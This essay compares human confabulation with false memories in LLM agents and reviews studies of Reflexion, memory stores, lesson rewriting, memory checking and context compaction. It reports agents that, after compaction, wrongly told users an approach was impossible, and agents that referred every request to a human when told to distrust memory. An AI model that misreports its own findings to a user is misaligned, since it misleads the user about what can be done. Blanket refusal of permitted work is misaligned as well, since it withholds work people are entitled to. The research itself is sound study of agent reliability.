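Researchers who prefer the term "confabulation" disagree on what it means. *ReFACT* (2025) defines it by how the text looks, as fluent, plausible text with subtle errors, such as the statement that mitochondria produce glucose. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines it by cause. It calls a wrong answer a confabulation if the model gets it wrong however the question is worded, for instance because the fact was missing from its training data. If the model can answer an equivalent question correctly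 without further training, the error is a "semantic illusion", like the answer "two" to the question about Moses and the ark.

That distinction is useful for models, but patients show the opposite pattern. Memory loss alone rarely makes people confabulate. Irene Kan's confabulating patients were unusually prone to semantic illusions, and many would know the right answer if they checked.

The word "confabulation" can also suggest a belief that nobody has demonstrated. In *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners*, Taveekitworachai, Abdullah and Thawonmas (2024) told models to use examples from a section of the prompt that did not exist, and likened the models' compliance to provoked confabulation. The instruction raised one model's score on a set of mathematics problems by 44.62% relative to its usual score. The model may have treated the examples as real, or the extra sentence may just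 have changed how it approached the problems. Either could explain the higher score. A model that ignored the instruction would also give the same answers as one that noticed the section was missing but didn't say so.

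## When a false account becomes the next memory

A patient who tells a false story may later remember it, just as an agent that writes a false note will later read it. In Schnider's account of reality filtering, an unfiltered thought goes back into memory as though it were real. This would explain why some patients later recall events they had only talked about.

An early Russian case may be an example. Nautilus' *The Confabulations of Oliver Sacks* describes a nineteenth-century journalist with severe amnesia from drinking, who believed he had written an article that he had barely begun to plan before he fell ill. He might have stored the plan and later remembered it as finished work. But he wrote articles for a living, so habit could explain the belief equally well.

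Patients can store a false story only if their memory still partly works, but patients who act on false memories are amnesic. Schnider therefore limits his claim to thoughts that patients manage to store. Some can store a good deal, since the confabulators in his 1996 study recognised recent pictures as well as other amnesics did. Even so, a patient who repeats a story every day may not remember telling it, because an old habit could produce it each time. Burgess and McNeil's patient, who confabulated about one narrow subject for twelve weeks, might have remembered his earlier answers or repeated the same failed memory search.

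Researchers could test whether a patient has stored a confabulation or is making it up again by recording it and asking about the same subject the next day. A patient who repeats incidental details, such as the colour of an imaginary taxi, has probably stored the story, while one who returns to the same theme with new details has probably made it up again.

### Clive Wearing's diary

A false belief can come back for years in someone who cannot remember having held it. Clive Wearing, an English musicologist, developed encephalitis from a herpes infection in March 1985, and afterwards he could remember new events for only seconds. He began to keep a diary. *The Abyss* (Sacks, 2007) describes hundreds of almost identical pages. At 2.10 p.m. Wearing wrote that he was "properly awake", at 2.14 that he was "finally awake" and at 2.35 that he was "completely awake". In another entry he recorded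 waking for the first time at 9.40 p.m., "despite my previous claims". He crossed this out and wrote that he had been fully conscious at 10.35 p.m., for the first time in many weeks, then cancelled that in his next entry.

Sacks's account calls for some caution. Reporting by the journalist Rachel Aviv, described in Nautilus and based partly on Sacks's private journals, suggests that he invented parts of some patients' stories. But there is other evidence for the diary. Servais, Gérard and colleagues (2026) quote similar entries in *Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients*. Wilson and Wearing (1995), in *Prisoner of Consciousness*, a case report that Wearing's wife Deborah co-wrote, state that he had believed for over eight years that he had just woken.

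The entries were sincere, false and connected with his memory loss, so they meet a broad definition of confabulation. But Wearing is not a typical confabulator. His diary had none of the plausible habits and routines that Dalla Barba and La Corte find in most confabulations. It consisted almost entirely of claims that he was now awake and that any earlier claim was wrong. He could not remember his recent past, and he concluded that he had been unconscious rather than replacing that past with a false one.

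Servais and colleagues met three more patients who kept feeling that they had just woken. One compared it to waking from a three-minute nap. All three had severe amnesia with inflammation of the hippocampus on both sides. Patients with Korsakoff syndrome, who often confabulate, do not typically report these awakenings. Not everyone with profound amnesia reports them either, so memory loss may not be the whole explanation. *Prominent and persistent loss of past awareness in amnesia* (2008), another report on Wearing, lists delusion, impaired consciousness and a coping strategy as possibilities in its subtitle. Sacks suspected that Wearing also had some frontal damage, because he was impulsive and joked compulsively, so Wearing's case does not show what damage to the hippocampus does by itself.

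Wearing had written evidence in his own hand that he had been awake a few minutes earlier, but he rejected it because it conflicted with how he felt. An agent, by contrast, usually accepts its notes because it has no experience of the earlier steps to check them against.

### Fourteen reflections about the wrong object

Reflexion is a method that lets an agent learn from failure without retraining its model. After a failed attempt, a language model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the program adds it to the agent's context for the next attempt. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined existing logs of Reflexion agents built on GPT-3.5 attempting tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent types commands to find, clean, heat and move objects. Each agent had up to 15 attempts and learned only whether it had succeeded.

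Dixit and colleagues wanted to find cases where the reflections had stopped changing. They defined a Reflection Repetition Rate (RRR):

RRR = reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one / all reflections after the first

A reflection counts as a near copy if its text scores at least 0.85 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. If an agent writes 14 reflections and seven of the last 13 nearly copy earlier ones, its RRR is 7/13, or about 0.54. Dixit and colleagues called a memory "frozen" when the rate was 0.5 or more. Of the 50 tasks that needed at least one reflection, 16 had frozen memories.

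In one of these tasks, the agent had to put a cool mug in the coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although the program showed it the correct task at the start of every attempt. Across the 16 tasks, none of the 121 reflections named the right object, though some had the right destination.

Zero out of 121 is surprising because the agent could read the task each time. The same result would appear if someone had matched the old logs to the wrong tasks. Running the original agent again would rule out this error, but every new run in the study had its memory deleted, used a different kind of reflection or used a newer model.

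| Condition | Model | Reflections naming the right object | Average RRR | Tasks solved, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logs | GPT-3.5 | 0 of 121 | 0.64 | Conflicting figures |
| Memory deleted before each attempt | GPT-3.5 | None to count | None | 2 |
| Program lists the failed actions | GPT-3.5 | 134 of 156 | 0.10 | 3 |
| Ordinary reflections | GPT-4o-mini | 142 of 142 | 0.53 | 2 |

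Deleting the memory helped the agent on only two of the 16 tasks. It solved both on the first attempt, whereas the logs show seven and eight attempts with memory. It did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts even with nothing false to read, so Dixit and colleagues conclude that those tasks were too hard for it.

The original results make that conclusion less secure. The paper counts none of the 16 tasks as solved under ordinary Reflexion, but it also reports that they took an average of 7.6 attempts to solve, and some as few as two. If the attempt counts are right, the agent solved some tasks with its faulty reflections and then failed them without any memory. The reflections would have helped on those tasks, even though they never named the right object.

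In the most successful repair, a program, not the model, identified the failures. It searched the log for commands that had received the reply "Nothing happens" and for actions the agent had repeated, then listed them in the prompt for the next reflection. The share of reflections naming the right object rose to 86%, and the agent solved three tasks. In the one that no other method solved, it had spent its first three attempts following a search route from an earlier room layout. However, the new prompt also began with the task, so some of the improvement in naming may just reflect the model copying the object's name from there.

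Naming the object is a crude test of whether a reflection is false. "I should have searched the drawers first" fails the test but might be good advice, while a reflection that mentions the mug can still be wrong about why the attempt failed. The RRR does not measure truth either. GPT-4o-mini named the right object every time, yet its average RRR of 0.53 was above the threshold for a frozen memory. Dixit and colleagues report a strong correlation between the RRR and the number of attempts a task took (r = 0.808). Part of this correlation is automatic, because every extra attempt adds a reflection and gives later ones more text to resemble.

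GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the result with GPT-4o-mini suggests that forgetting which object to look for is a weakness of older models. GPT-4o-mini had a different problem. In one task, it typed text from its numbered plans as commands on nine attempts in a row, and the simulator could not execute them.

Dixit and colleagues blame vague feedback for the frozen memories. An agent told only that it failed has to guess which step went wrong, and it may then repeat the guess. In an online-shopping test with this kind of feedback, 55 of 67 tasks had frozen memories. In a programming test, where the agent could see which test case had failed, four of 23 did. Shopping and programming differ in many other ways, but the explanation is plausible. It also resembles a claim from the treatment trial with confabulating patients, that a vague correction can prompt another false story.

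### When a remark becomes a fact

A correctly recorded statement can also become false later. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested this with two memory programs, mem0 and LangMem, which extract facts from conversations and store them for later sessions. Early in each conversation, someone mentioned that an employee called Alice was an admin, which gave her wide access to a computer system, and the talk then moved to other subjects. In reality, Alice later became a viewer, with much narrower access. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then decided whether to grant her requests.

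When the conversation included the correction, both programs stored the new status, and the agent wrongly granted none of the 16 requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, both programs kept the statement that Alice had been promoted to admin, with no sign that it might be out of date. The agent then wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

The avoidable error was treating a passing remark as a settled fact; no program could have known about a change that nobody reported. Kwon tested how much the wording mattered by giving five models the same false claim in different forms. The table shows the share of requests that each model wrongly granted.

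| Stored claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, attributed to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The repeated 81% reflects the mix of requests that Kwon chose, so it is not five separate measurements of how easily the models are misled. Comparing the rows is more informative. Naming an ordinary user as the source made little difference except to Haiku, and naming an official record made no difference. Expressing doubt usually changed the decision.

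Adding "reportedly" to the claim that Alice was an admin had little effect. Four of the models granted as many requests as they did for the plain assertion. GPT-4o-mini and Llama never discussed the word when explaining the 19 decisions that Kwon examined for each. Sonnet mentioned the uncertainty in 18 of 19, in one case noting that it was relying on memory instead of a verified source, but granted the requests anyway. Like patients' own explanations, these may not reveal how the model reached its decision, but they suggest that an agent can notice that a source is weak without changing what it does.

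Kwon's agents often had the source available but gave it no weight, so their error is not quite the one in Johnson's source-monitoring theory. They resemble a person who remembers that something was gossip but acts on it because it sounded certain.

Kwon also instructed the memory program to preserve any doubt in the original remark. Wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and agents still acted on statements that speakers had made with confidence. Telling agents to distrust their memory was less useful, because they then referred every request to a human, even when the memory was correct. The three models that Kwon tested made no errors when they could consult a reliable staff directory. The scenarios were small and artificial, so the percentages do not indicate how often such errors occur in real use.

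### Correct solutions that turn into bad advice

Even true material can deteriorate when a model keeps rewriting it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied agents that turn past work into general lessons. They used ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 could solve 19 of the puzzles without any memory. The researchers had it write lessons from the correct solutions to those 19, updating its notes after each one. After ten rounds, it solved only ten of them. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19.

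Choosing puzzles that a model has already solved can inflate its starting score, because some of those successes may have been lucky. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment ten times with 33 puzzles. GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. An inflated starting score cannot explain the fall between the first and tenth rounds.

The decline also occurred in newer models that could inspect, revise and delete their own notes. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from a peak of 58% to 48%, which was still better than its 40% without memory, so notes can get worse and still be useful overall.

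Some lessons lost the conditions under which they applied. In the simulated household, advice about moving an object misled agents when the task also required cleaning it. In the shopping test, one stored procedure made the agent more likely to keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now", and deleting that entry raised its success rate. These errors are mostly bad generalisations rather than invented events, but they resemble patients' habit-based confabulations.

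To find out which part of the updating caused the damage, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same material in the same order but restricted what it could do with its notes.

| How the model kept its notes | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes | 43.2% |
| Could only add notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Could add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
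| Could only add notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the original solutions, with no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step, but their figures also suggest that bad notes did much of their harm by influencing later notes. Preventing both rewriting and deletion gained 6.8 percentage points, and hiding the old notes while the model wrote new ones gained another 20. The version with hidden notes still scored 6.6 points below the original solutions, which suggests that the model also lost something when it first turned a solution into a lesson. Deletion clearly helped too, and these effects might differ in size if the researchers applied the restrictions in a different order.

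### Copied errors and recurring errors

Unsupported plans rarely persist the way facts and lessons do. Min and Chen found that only 5.3% of the unsupported decisions and to-dos in their agents' summaries were still there three summaries later. The summariser kept adding new ones because it was repeatedly instructed to list decisions and to-dos.

A to-do probably disappears quickly because the agent carries it out or moves on, and the summariser has instructions to drop stale details. Alice's status remains in memory until someone reports a change, and an agent that never doubts it has no reason to ask. General lessons can last even longer, since they seem relevant to every new task and the model reads them each time it writes a new one.

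The agent that wrote about a tomato 14 times could have been copying its earlier reflections or making the same mistake again each time. Deleting the memory helps separate these explanations. In the two tasks that the agent solved immediately after the deletion, the old reflections were probably the obstacle. In the other 14 tasks, it failed without them, but the study does not establish whether it would have made the same mistake about the object.

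Wearing's diary is the clearest human example of an error that returns without being copied. He rejected his previous entries and still wrote almost the same thing again. Crossing them out could not prevent this, because the memory loss that led to each entry remained. Likewise, deleting a false to-do helps an agent only until the next summary. Deleting a stale fact, however, can remove it for good if the program no longer has the conversation it came from.

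An experimenter could test any recurring error by deleting the false entry from an agent's record, leaving everything else unchanged and letting the agent continue through several more summaries. If the error did not return, the agent had been relying on the stored copy. If it did return, the experimenter would need to look for its cause in the remaining history, the instructions or the model itself.

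## What restores checking in patients and in agents

Deleting a false entry from an agent's record helps only briefly if the agent writes it again. Lasting recovery in patients also requires a change in how they produce or check memories, which often happens without treatment. Schnider, Ptak and colleagues (2000) re-examined eight patients 18 months after they had begun to confabulate (*Recovery from spontaneous confabulations parallels recovery of temporal confusion in memory*). Seven eventually stopped, but those with damage to the basal forebrain remained amnesic.

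The patients who stopped confabulating but stayed amnesic must have recovered something other than memory. Schnider's group thinks it was reality filtering. Patients did better on the picture task as they stopped confabulating and, according to Schnider, regained their orientation, but their scores on ordinary memory and executive tests did not track their recovery.

Bajo and colleagues found a less clear result in 24 confabulating patients. On average, errors on the picture task declined along with confabulation, but the two did not correlate closely. Memory and executive scores predicted recovery better. Confabulating patients were also unusually elated and unaware of their difficulties, but neither trait correlated with how severe the confabulation was or how fast it declined. The results may differ because Bajo's group counted false answers in Dalla Barba's interview, while Schnider's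 followed patients who acted on false memories.

Natural recovery makes treatments hard to judge. Unprompted confabulation usually stops within three years in Korsakoff patients, so those who improve during long therapy might have improved without it. But recovery is not always quick, even with treatment. Brooks (2022), in *Exploring the clinical management of confabulation within neuropsychology services*, reviews 13 treatment studies, including one of outpatients with ruptured anterior communicating artery aneurysms. In that study, eight of the 13 patients were still confabulating at the end of therapy, although their practical abilities had improved.

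### Nine sessions of correcting every error

Mónica Triviño and her colleagues in Granada controlled for natural recovery by comparing treated patients with patients on a waiting list. Their trial, *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, included 20 patients who had confabulated for at least three months without improving. Ten had had a stroke in the area of the right middle cerebral artery, four had head injuries and only three had ACoA aneurysms. The researchers excluded people with dementia or a history of alcohol abuse, so the results may not apply to most Korsakoff patients.

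Ten patients began treatment at once and ten waited three weeks. Five of those who waited then had the treatment, and the other five left hospital before they could. The researchers did not assign patients at random. At first they went by order of arrival, but some in the waiting group went home before their turn. After that, they put patients who lived in the city on the waiting list and treated those from elsewhere immediately.

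The treatment took nine sessions, three a week. In each session, the patient learned 12 items and recalled them straight away and again ten minutes later. Some sessions used words and pictures, others news stories and celebrities, and others photographs and facts from the lives of the patient and the therapist. The patient imagined some of the items, such as an animal of his choice. After recalling an item, he had to say whether he had seen, heard or imagined it, and whether it came from the therapist or himself.

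The therapist then went through all the answers, pointing out every error without giving patients the benefit of the doubt, and showed them the original items again so that they could see their mistakes. She also told them to think before they answered, and that "not answering is better than guessing". To measure progress, the researchers held three sessions without feedback before the treatment and repeated them afterwards, using material not used in the nine treatment sessions.

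| Group | Patients | Confabulations | Correct answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated at once, before | 10 | 30.0 | 22.0 | 26.3 |
| Treated at once, after | 10 | 8.1 | 42.6 | 22.3 |
| Waiting list, at the start | 10 | 29.9 | 20.9 | 29.5 |
| Waiting list, three weeks later | 10 | 35.5 | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| Waiting list, after later treatment | 5 | 11.0 | 39.2 | 22.6 |

After treatment, patients gave almost twice as many correct answers and did not leave more items unanswered, as they would have if the treatment had only made them more cautious. In Dalla Barba's interview, the average number of false answers among the 15 treated patients fell from 17.4 to 7.4. All 15 had acted on false memories before treatment, nearly all of them daily. Afterwards, relatives and therapists reported this in only two, and only occasionally. None of the ten patients on the waiting list had improved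 in this respect by the end of the three weeks.

The difference is too large to dismiss, but the trial probably exaggerates it. The therapist knew which group each patient was in, and treated patients had practised this kind of recall nine times, while the others had received no comparable attention. The trial also followed up very few patients. Three patients tested after three months gave 14.7 false answers on average, and their scores varied so widely that at least one must have given more than 20. One patient gave none after nine months, and another gave six after 18 months, so the claim that the benefit lasts 18 months is based on one person.

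Patients on the waiting list got worse, giving more false answers and leaving fewer items blank. Triviño and colleagues infer that uncorrected confabulation leads to more confabulation. But both tests used the same material, so the items may have seemed vaguely familiar the second time, making patients more likely to answer.

The treatment apparently did not improve storage, since patients still recalled very few words from a list after a delay. However, they added about half as many false words and mistook fewer new words for old ones. Triviño and colleagues take this as a sign that patients had been able to check their memories but had not been doing so, and suspect that the original fault lies in attention. When asked what was missing from a picture of a table without one of its legs, patients suggested a tablecloth or a vase. In an abstract line drawing, they fixed on a triangle and drew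 a house. If one detail brings up one memory so strongly that no alternative competes with it, nothing prompts the patient to check. This explanation is still speculative, since the slight rise in picture test scores after treatment was not statistically significant.

### Clickers, diaries and a detective's checklist

Relatives often correct patients, usually without success. They can rarely produce decisive evidence about a supposed recent event, and Triviño and colleagues suggest that patients may trust their relatives less than they trust a therapist. Agreeing with the patient may be no better. In *Momentary Confabulations as Interactional Achievements*, McVittie, McKinlay and colleagues found that interviewers who went along with false accounts heard more of them.

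Some patients can learn to monitor themselves. Brooks describes a 42-year-old man who swore constantly and had confabulatory outbursts six years after an ACoA rupture. In interviews on familiar topics, he pressed a hand-held clicker whenever he noticed himself swearing, while the therapist kept a separate count. He earned praise when the two counts were close. His confabulatory outbursts fell from 5.65 a day to 0.15, about one a week. Natural recovery is unlikely after six years, but his medication may have contributed. He had practised noticing swear words rather than false memories, so the improvement suggests that monitoring one kind of speech can carry over to another.

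Diaries have a more mixed record. A diary helps only if the patient makes accurate entries, remembers to consult them and believes them. Many patients have severe memory loss or trouble writing, and those who are unaware of their impairment see no point in keeping a diary. Clive Wearing could read his earlier entries but crossed them out. Where diaries did help, other people usually prompted the patient to use them. Burgess and McNeil's patient confabulated about one narrow subject. Over five weeks, with cues from his family, he learned to check his belief against a diary and stopped acting on the belief.

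*Developing awareness of confabulation through psychological formulation* (Fish and Forrester, 2018) reports a similar approach with a young man who was still confabulating more than three years after a head injury. He logged real events in a calendar and used a Sherlock Holmes-style checklist to work out whether a remembered event had happened. He and his family said he confabulated less. However, evidence does not always correct false memories of important events in a patient's life. Another patient spent two years of weekly sessions listening to recordings of his own statements and comparing them with photographs and letters. He became aware of his disorder and confabulated less overall, but his false memories of particular life events did not change.

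Errorless learning is almost the opposite of Triviño's approach. Staff give the patient the correct information before he can make a mistake, and avoid questions and confrontation. In a study of Korsakoff patients who had lived in nursing homes for about seven years on average, this training reduced provoked confabulation but not spontaneous confabulation. The staff who rated the patients were no longer asking them many questions, so the patients may have had fewer occasions to give false answers. Both methods still give the patient a definite correct answer, unlike a relative's vague objection.

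In *Interventions for confabulation*, Francis, MacCallum and Pierce (2022) found that most of the ten types of treatment they reviewed reduced or eliminated confabulation. Such different methods are unlikely to work almost equally well. Ten of the 13 studies in Brooks's review were case studies, and many of them began within months of the injury. Therapists are also more likely to publish successes than failures.

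### Checking an agent's memories before storing them

A program can make an agent's model check each new memory against the history before storing it. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, tested this on 400 entries that memory-writing programs had extracted from long conversations, with citations to the source passages. Two models judged whether the history supported each entry, and a further blind judgement settled disagreements. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of the verdicts in a sample. Of the 391 entries with a clear verdict, the history supported 313 and did not support 78.

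The citations were insufficient for 42.5% of the entries in one set of conversations and 51.0% in the other. When the judges saw up to 12 further passages from earlier in the conversation, they found support for about 60% of these entries. A checker that reads only the citations will therefore tend to reject true memories.

Liu and Zhao then had three fairly small models decide which entries to store. They gave the models either the citations alone or the citations with the wider history. In a third condition, they gave the models the wider history and also required them to verify each fact, relation and qualification in the entry separately.

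| Checking model | What it used | Unsupported entries accepted | Valid entries accepted | Valid entries with incomplete citations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Citations | 84.6% | 90.4% | 82.1% |
| Qwen | Wider history | 80.8% | 90.1% | 93.8% |
| Qwen | Wider history, detailed check | 76.9% | 90.7% | 92.9% |
| Gemma | Citations | 66.7% | 83.7% | 58.0% |
| Gemma | Wider history | 76.9% | 97.1% | 95.5% |
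| Gemma | Wider history, detailed check | 59.0% | 93.9% | 92.0% |
| Llama | Citations | 83.3% | 94.6% | 85.7% |
| Llama | Wider history | 89.7% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama | Wider history, detailed check | 88.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |

With the wider history, the models accepted many valid entries they would otherwise have rejected, but they did not reliably block false ones, and Gemma and Llama accepted more of them. With the detailed check, Qwen blocked 18 of the 78 unsupported entries and rejected about 29 valid ones. Gemma did better, blocking 32 and rejecting about 19 valid ones. Llama blocked nine and rejected eight valid ones. If a program stored everything without checking, 20% of its memories would be unsupported. Gemma's check would reduce this to about 14%, and Llama's only to 18%.

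The false entries were often close to the truth. In one conversation, a woman called Sharon Brown hoped to set up a sports academy and, separately, had supportive friends. According to the stored memory, she was building the academy with her friends' support. The academy and the supportive friends both came from the conversation, but nobody had said that the academy was under way or that her friends were involved.

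In a controlled experiment, Qwen caught only 8.6% of false entries when related material was scattered through the history. When Liu and Zhao replaced that material with irrelevant passages, the models accepted at most 10% of the false entries, compared with 65% to 88% before. The models apparently treated a large amount of related material as support for the whole claim. This resembles Asher Koriat's finding about people's sense of knowing an answer.

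A stricter check can reject more valid entries. Liu and Zhao gave the checkers four additional true details to verify in each valid entry. Qwen still accepted 98.1% of the entries, but Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%. Each added detail is another chance for the checker to make a mistake. If a checker wrongly failed one true detail in ten and rejected any entry with a failed detail, it would reject about 41% of valid entries with five independent details (1 − 0.9⁵).

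Withholding a memory that a question depended on raised a model's failure rate by 93 to 99.5 percentage points, and supplying a distorted version raised it by 84 to 93 points. But an agent that admits it has no record does less harm than one that confidently gives a false answer, so a program should probably tolerate more failures of the first kind.

### The plan that an agent declared impossible

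Checking stored entries cannot recover what compaction has removed. Woolford and Suzuki studied such a loss in the session where an agent had decided to intercept Pi's copy function. After compaction, the agent concluded that an extension could not intercept copying, built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. When the user, played by another model, objected, the agent found the method again.

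The researchers restarted the session 35 times with Pi's standard summary and also tested two other ways of shortening the history. A popular extension, pi-vcc, uses fixed rules to keep the start of the user's request, a list of files, a few commands and the most recent stretch of work. Woolford's own method, transparent-compact-pi (TC), also uses fixed rules, but keeps every user message and all the agent's visible text word for word and in order. It cuts each tool call to a short line and removes the results and the agent's reasoning. The agent then receives a description of what is missing, a request to "distinguish earlier claims from supporting evidence", and a tool for searching the full log, including the reasoning.

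A run counted as keeping the plan if its finished code intercepted Pi's own copying. Separate copies of a model scored the code without knowing which method had produced it, and their scores agreed on every run.

| What the agent had to work from | Runs | Kept the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, no compaction | 15 | 15 (100%) |
| TC | 35 | 24 (69%) |
| TC without the explanations to the agent | 35 | 20 (57%) |
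| TC without access to earlier reasoning | 70 | 40 (57%) |
| Pi's standard summary | 35 | 13 (37%) |
| pi-vcc | 35 | 12 (34%) |

With its full history, the agent always continued as planned, so compaction caused the change of course. TC did significantly better than both alternatives. It still did better when the agent could not search its earlier reasoning, the only place where the agent had stated the decision. This is probably because TC preserves the agent's visible remarks and actions, which had followed from the decision and still indicated it. Agents that already had the plan in mind when they reread the relevant code kept to it in 65 of 76 cases, compared with 38 of 86 for agents that did not have it in mind.

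Agents working from Pi's summary often treated its conclusion as their own finding. One wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that no official way to intercept copying existed, but that claim came from the summariser. This is very close to the source error in Johnson's theory of confabulation. Twelve of the 35 agents doubted a claim in the summary and checked it, but it was nearly always a claim about trailing spaces, which a quick test could settle.

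These results come from a single episode and mainly from one small model, Qwen3.8-27B. With a larger model, GPT-6.1 Terra, TC without access to reasoning kept the plan in 14 of 20 runs, and Pi's summary kept it in none. The episode came from a session in which pi-vcc had already failed, so the comparison may be unfair to pi-vcc. In earlier work by the same researchers, TC retained facts better than Pi's summary, but the gap was smaller with a still stronger model, so better models may need TC less.

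### Correction from outside and its price

The user's objection helped the agent in roughly the same way that the therapist's feedback helped Triviño's patients. In both cases, someone else identified the error and there was solid evidence to examine, the original items for the patients and Pi's code for the agent. A program's list of failed commands helps an agent for the same reason. But the patients' improvement extended to other tests and to life at home, whereas an agent whose weights don't change can keep a correction only in its record, and a later summary may omit it.

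Patients and agents benefit from independent records because a faulty memory has not shaped them. The therapist's items, family photographs and recorded interviews all have this advantage over a diary that the patient writes alone. But an independent record can still omit information an agent needs. Agents using pi-vcc's digest, which no model writes, lost their plan as often as those using a summary, because the digest left out most of what the agents had said about their aims.

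Separating claims from evidence also seems useful, though less clearly. Triviño's patients practised naming the source of each memory, and their source errors fell from 25.1 to 12.2 on average. Their confabulation also improved, but this practice was only one part of the treatment and may not have been the cause. For agents, the distinction between a plan and an event is particularly easy to lose. When models in Liu and Zhao's study repeatedly rewrote stored memories, the share of memories with this kind of error rose from 12–16% to 78–93% by the fourth round, though other conditions also changed between rounds.

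TC's explanations had no statistically clear effect on whether agents kept the plan, but they did affect what agents looked for. Eight of 37 searches of the log concerned earlier designs or decisions when agents had the explanations, compared with none of 37 when they didn't. Woolford and Suzuki compare this to research on people who have lost half of their field of vision. When shown half a circle, those who are unaware of the loss see a whole one, while those who know where they can't see report only the half that is there.

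Patients in the trial gave more correct answers and fewer false ones, and they did not leave more items blank. In Liu and Zhao's audit, when the detailed check was added to the wider history, only one model, Qwen, improved at both rejecting unsupported entries and accepting valid ones, and the gains were small. Its acceptance rate fell from 80.8% to 76.9% for unsupported entries and rose from 90.1% to 90.7% for valid ones. The therapist could correct every error because she had chosen the material and knew the right answers. A model checking another model's entry has to work out the right answer, so it can reject true entries as well as accept false ones.

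Triviño and colleagues left imagined items out of the sessions on personal memories because the therapist could not have compared them with reality. An agent's full transcript, by contrast, can be kept on disk, and the agent can use it to settle many disputes about what happened exactly, provided it looks in time. Six of the eight searches for earlier decisions under TC returned the lost plan. Five of the agents that found the plan adopted it at once and carried it out. The sixth searched only after it had settled on another approach, and still told the user that the built-in copying could not be replaced.
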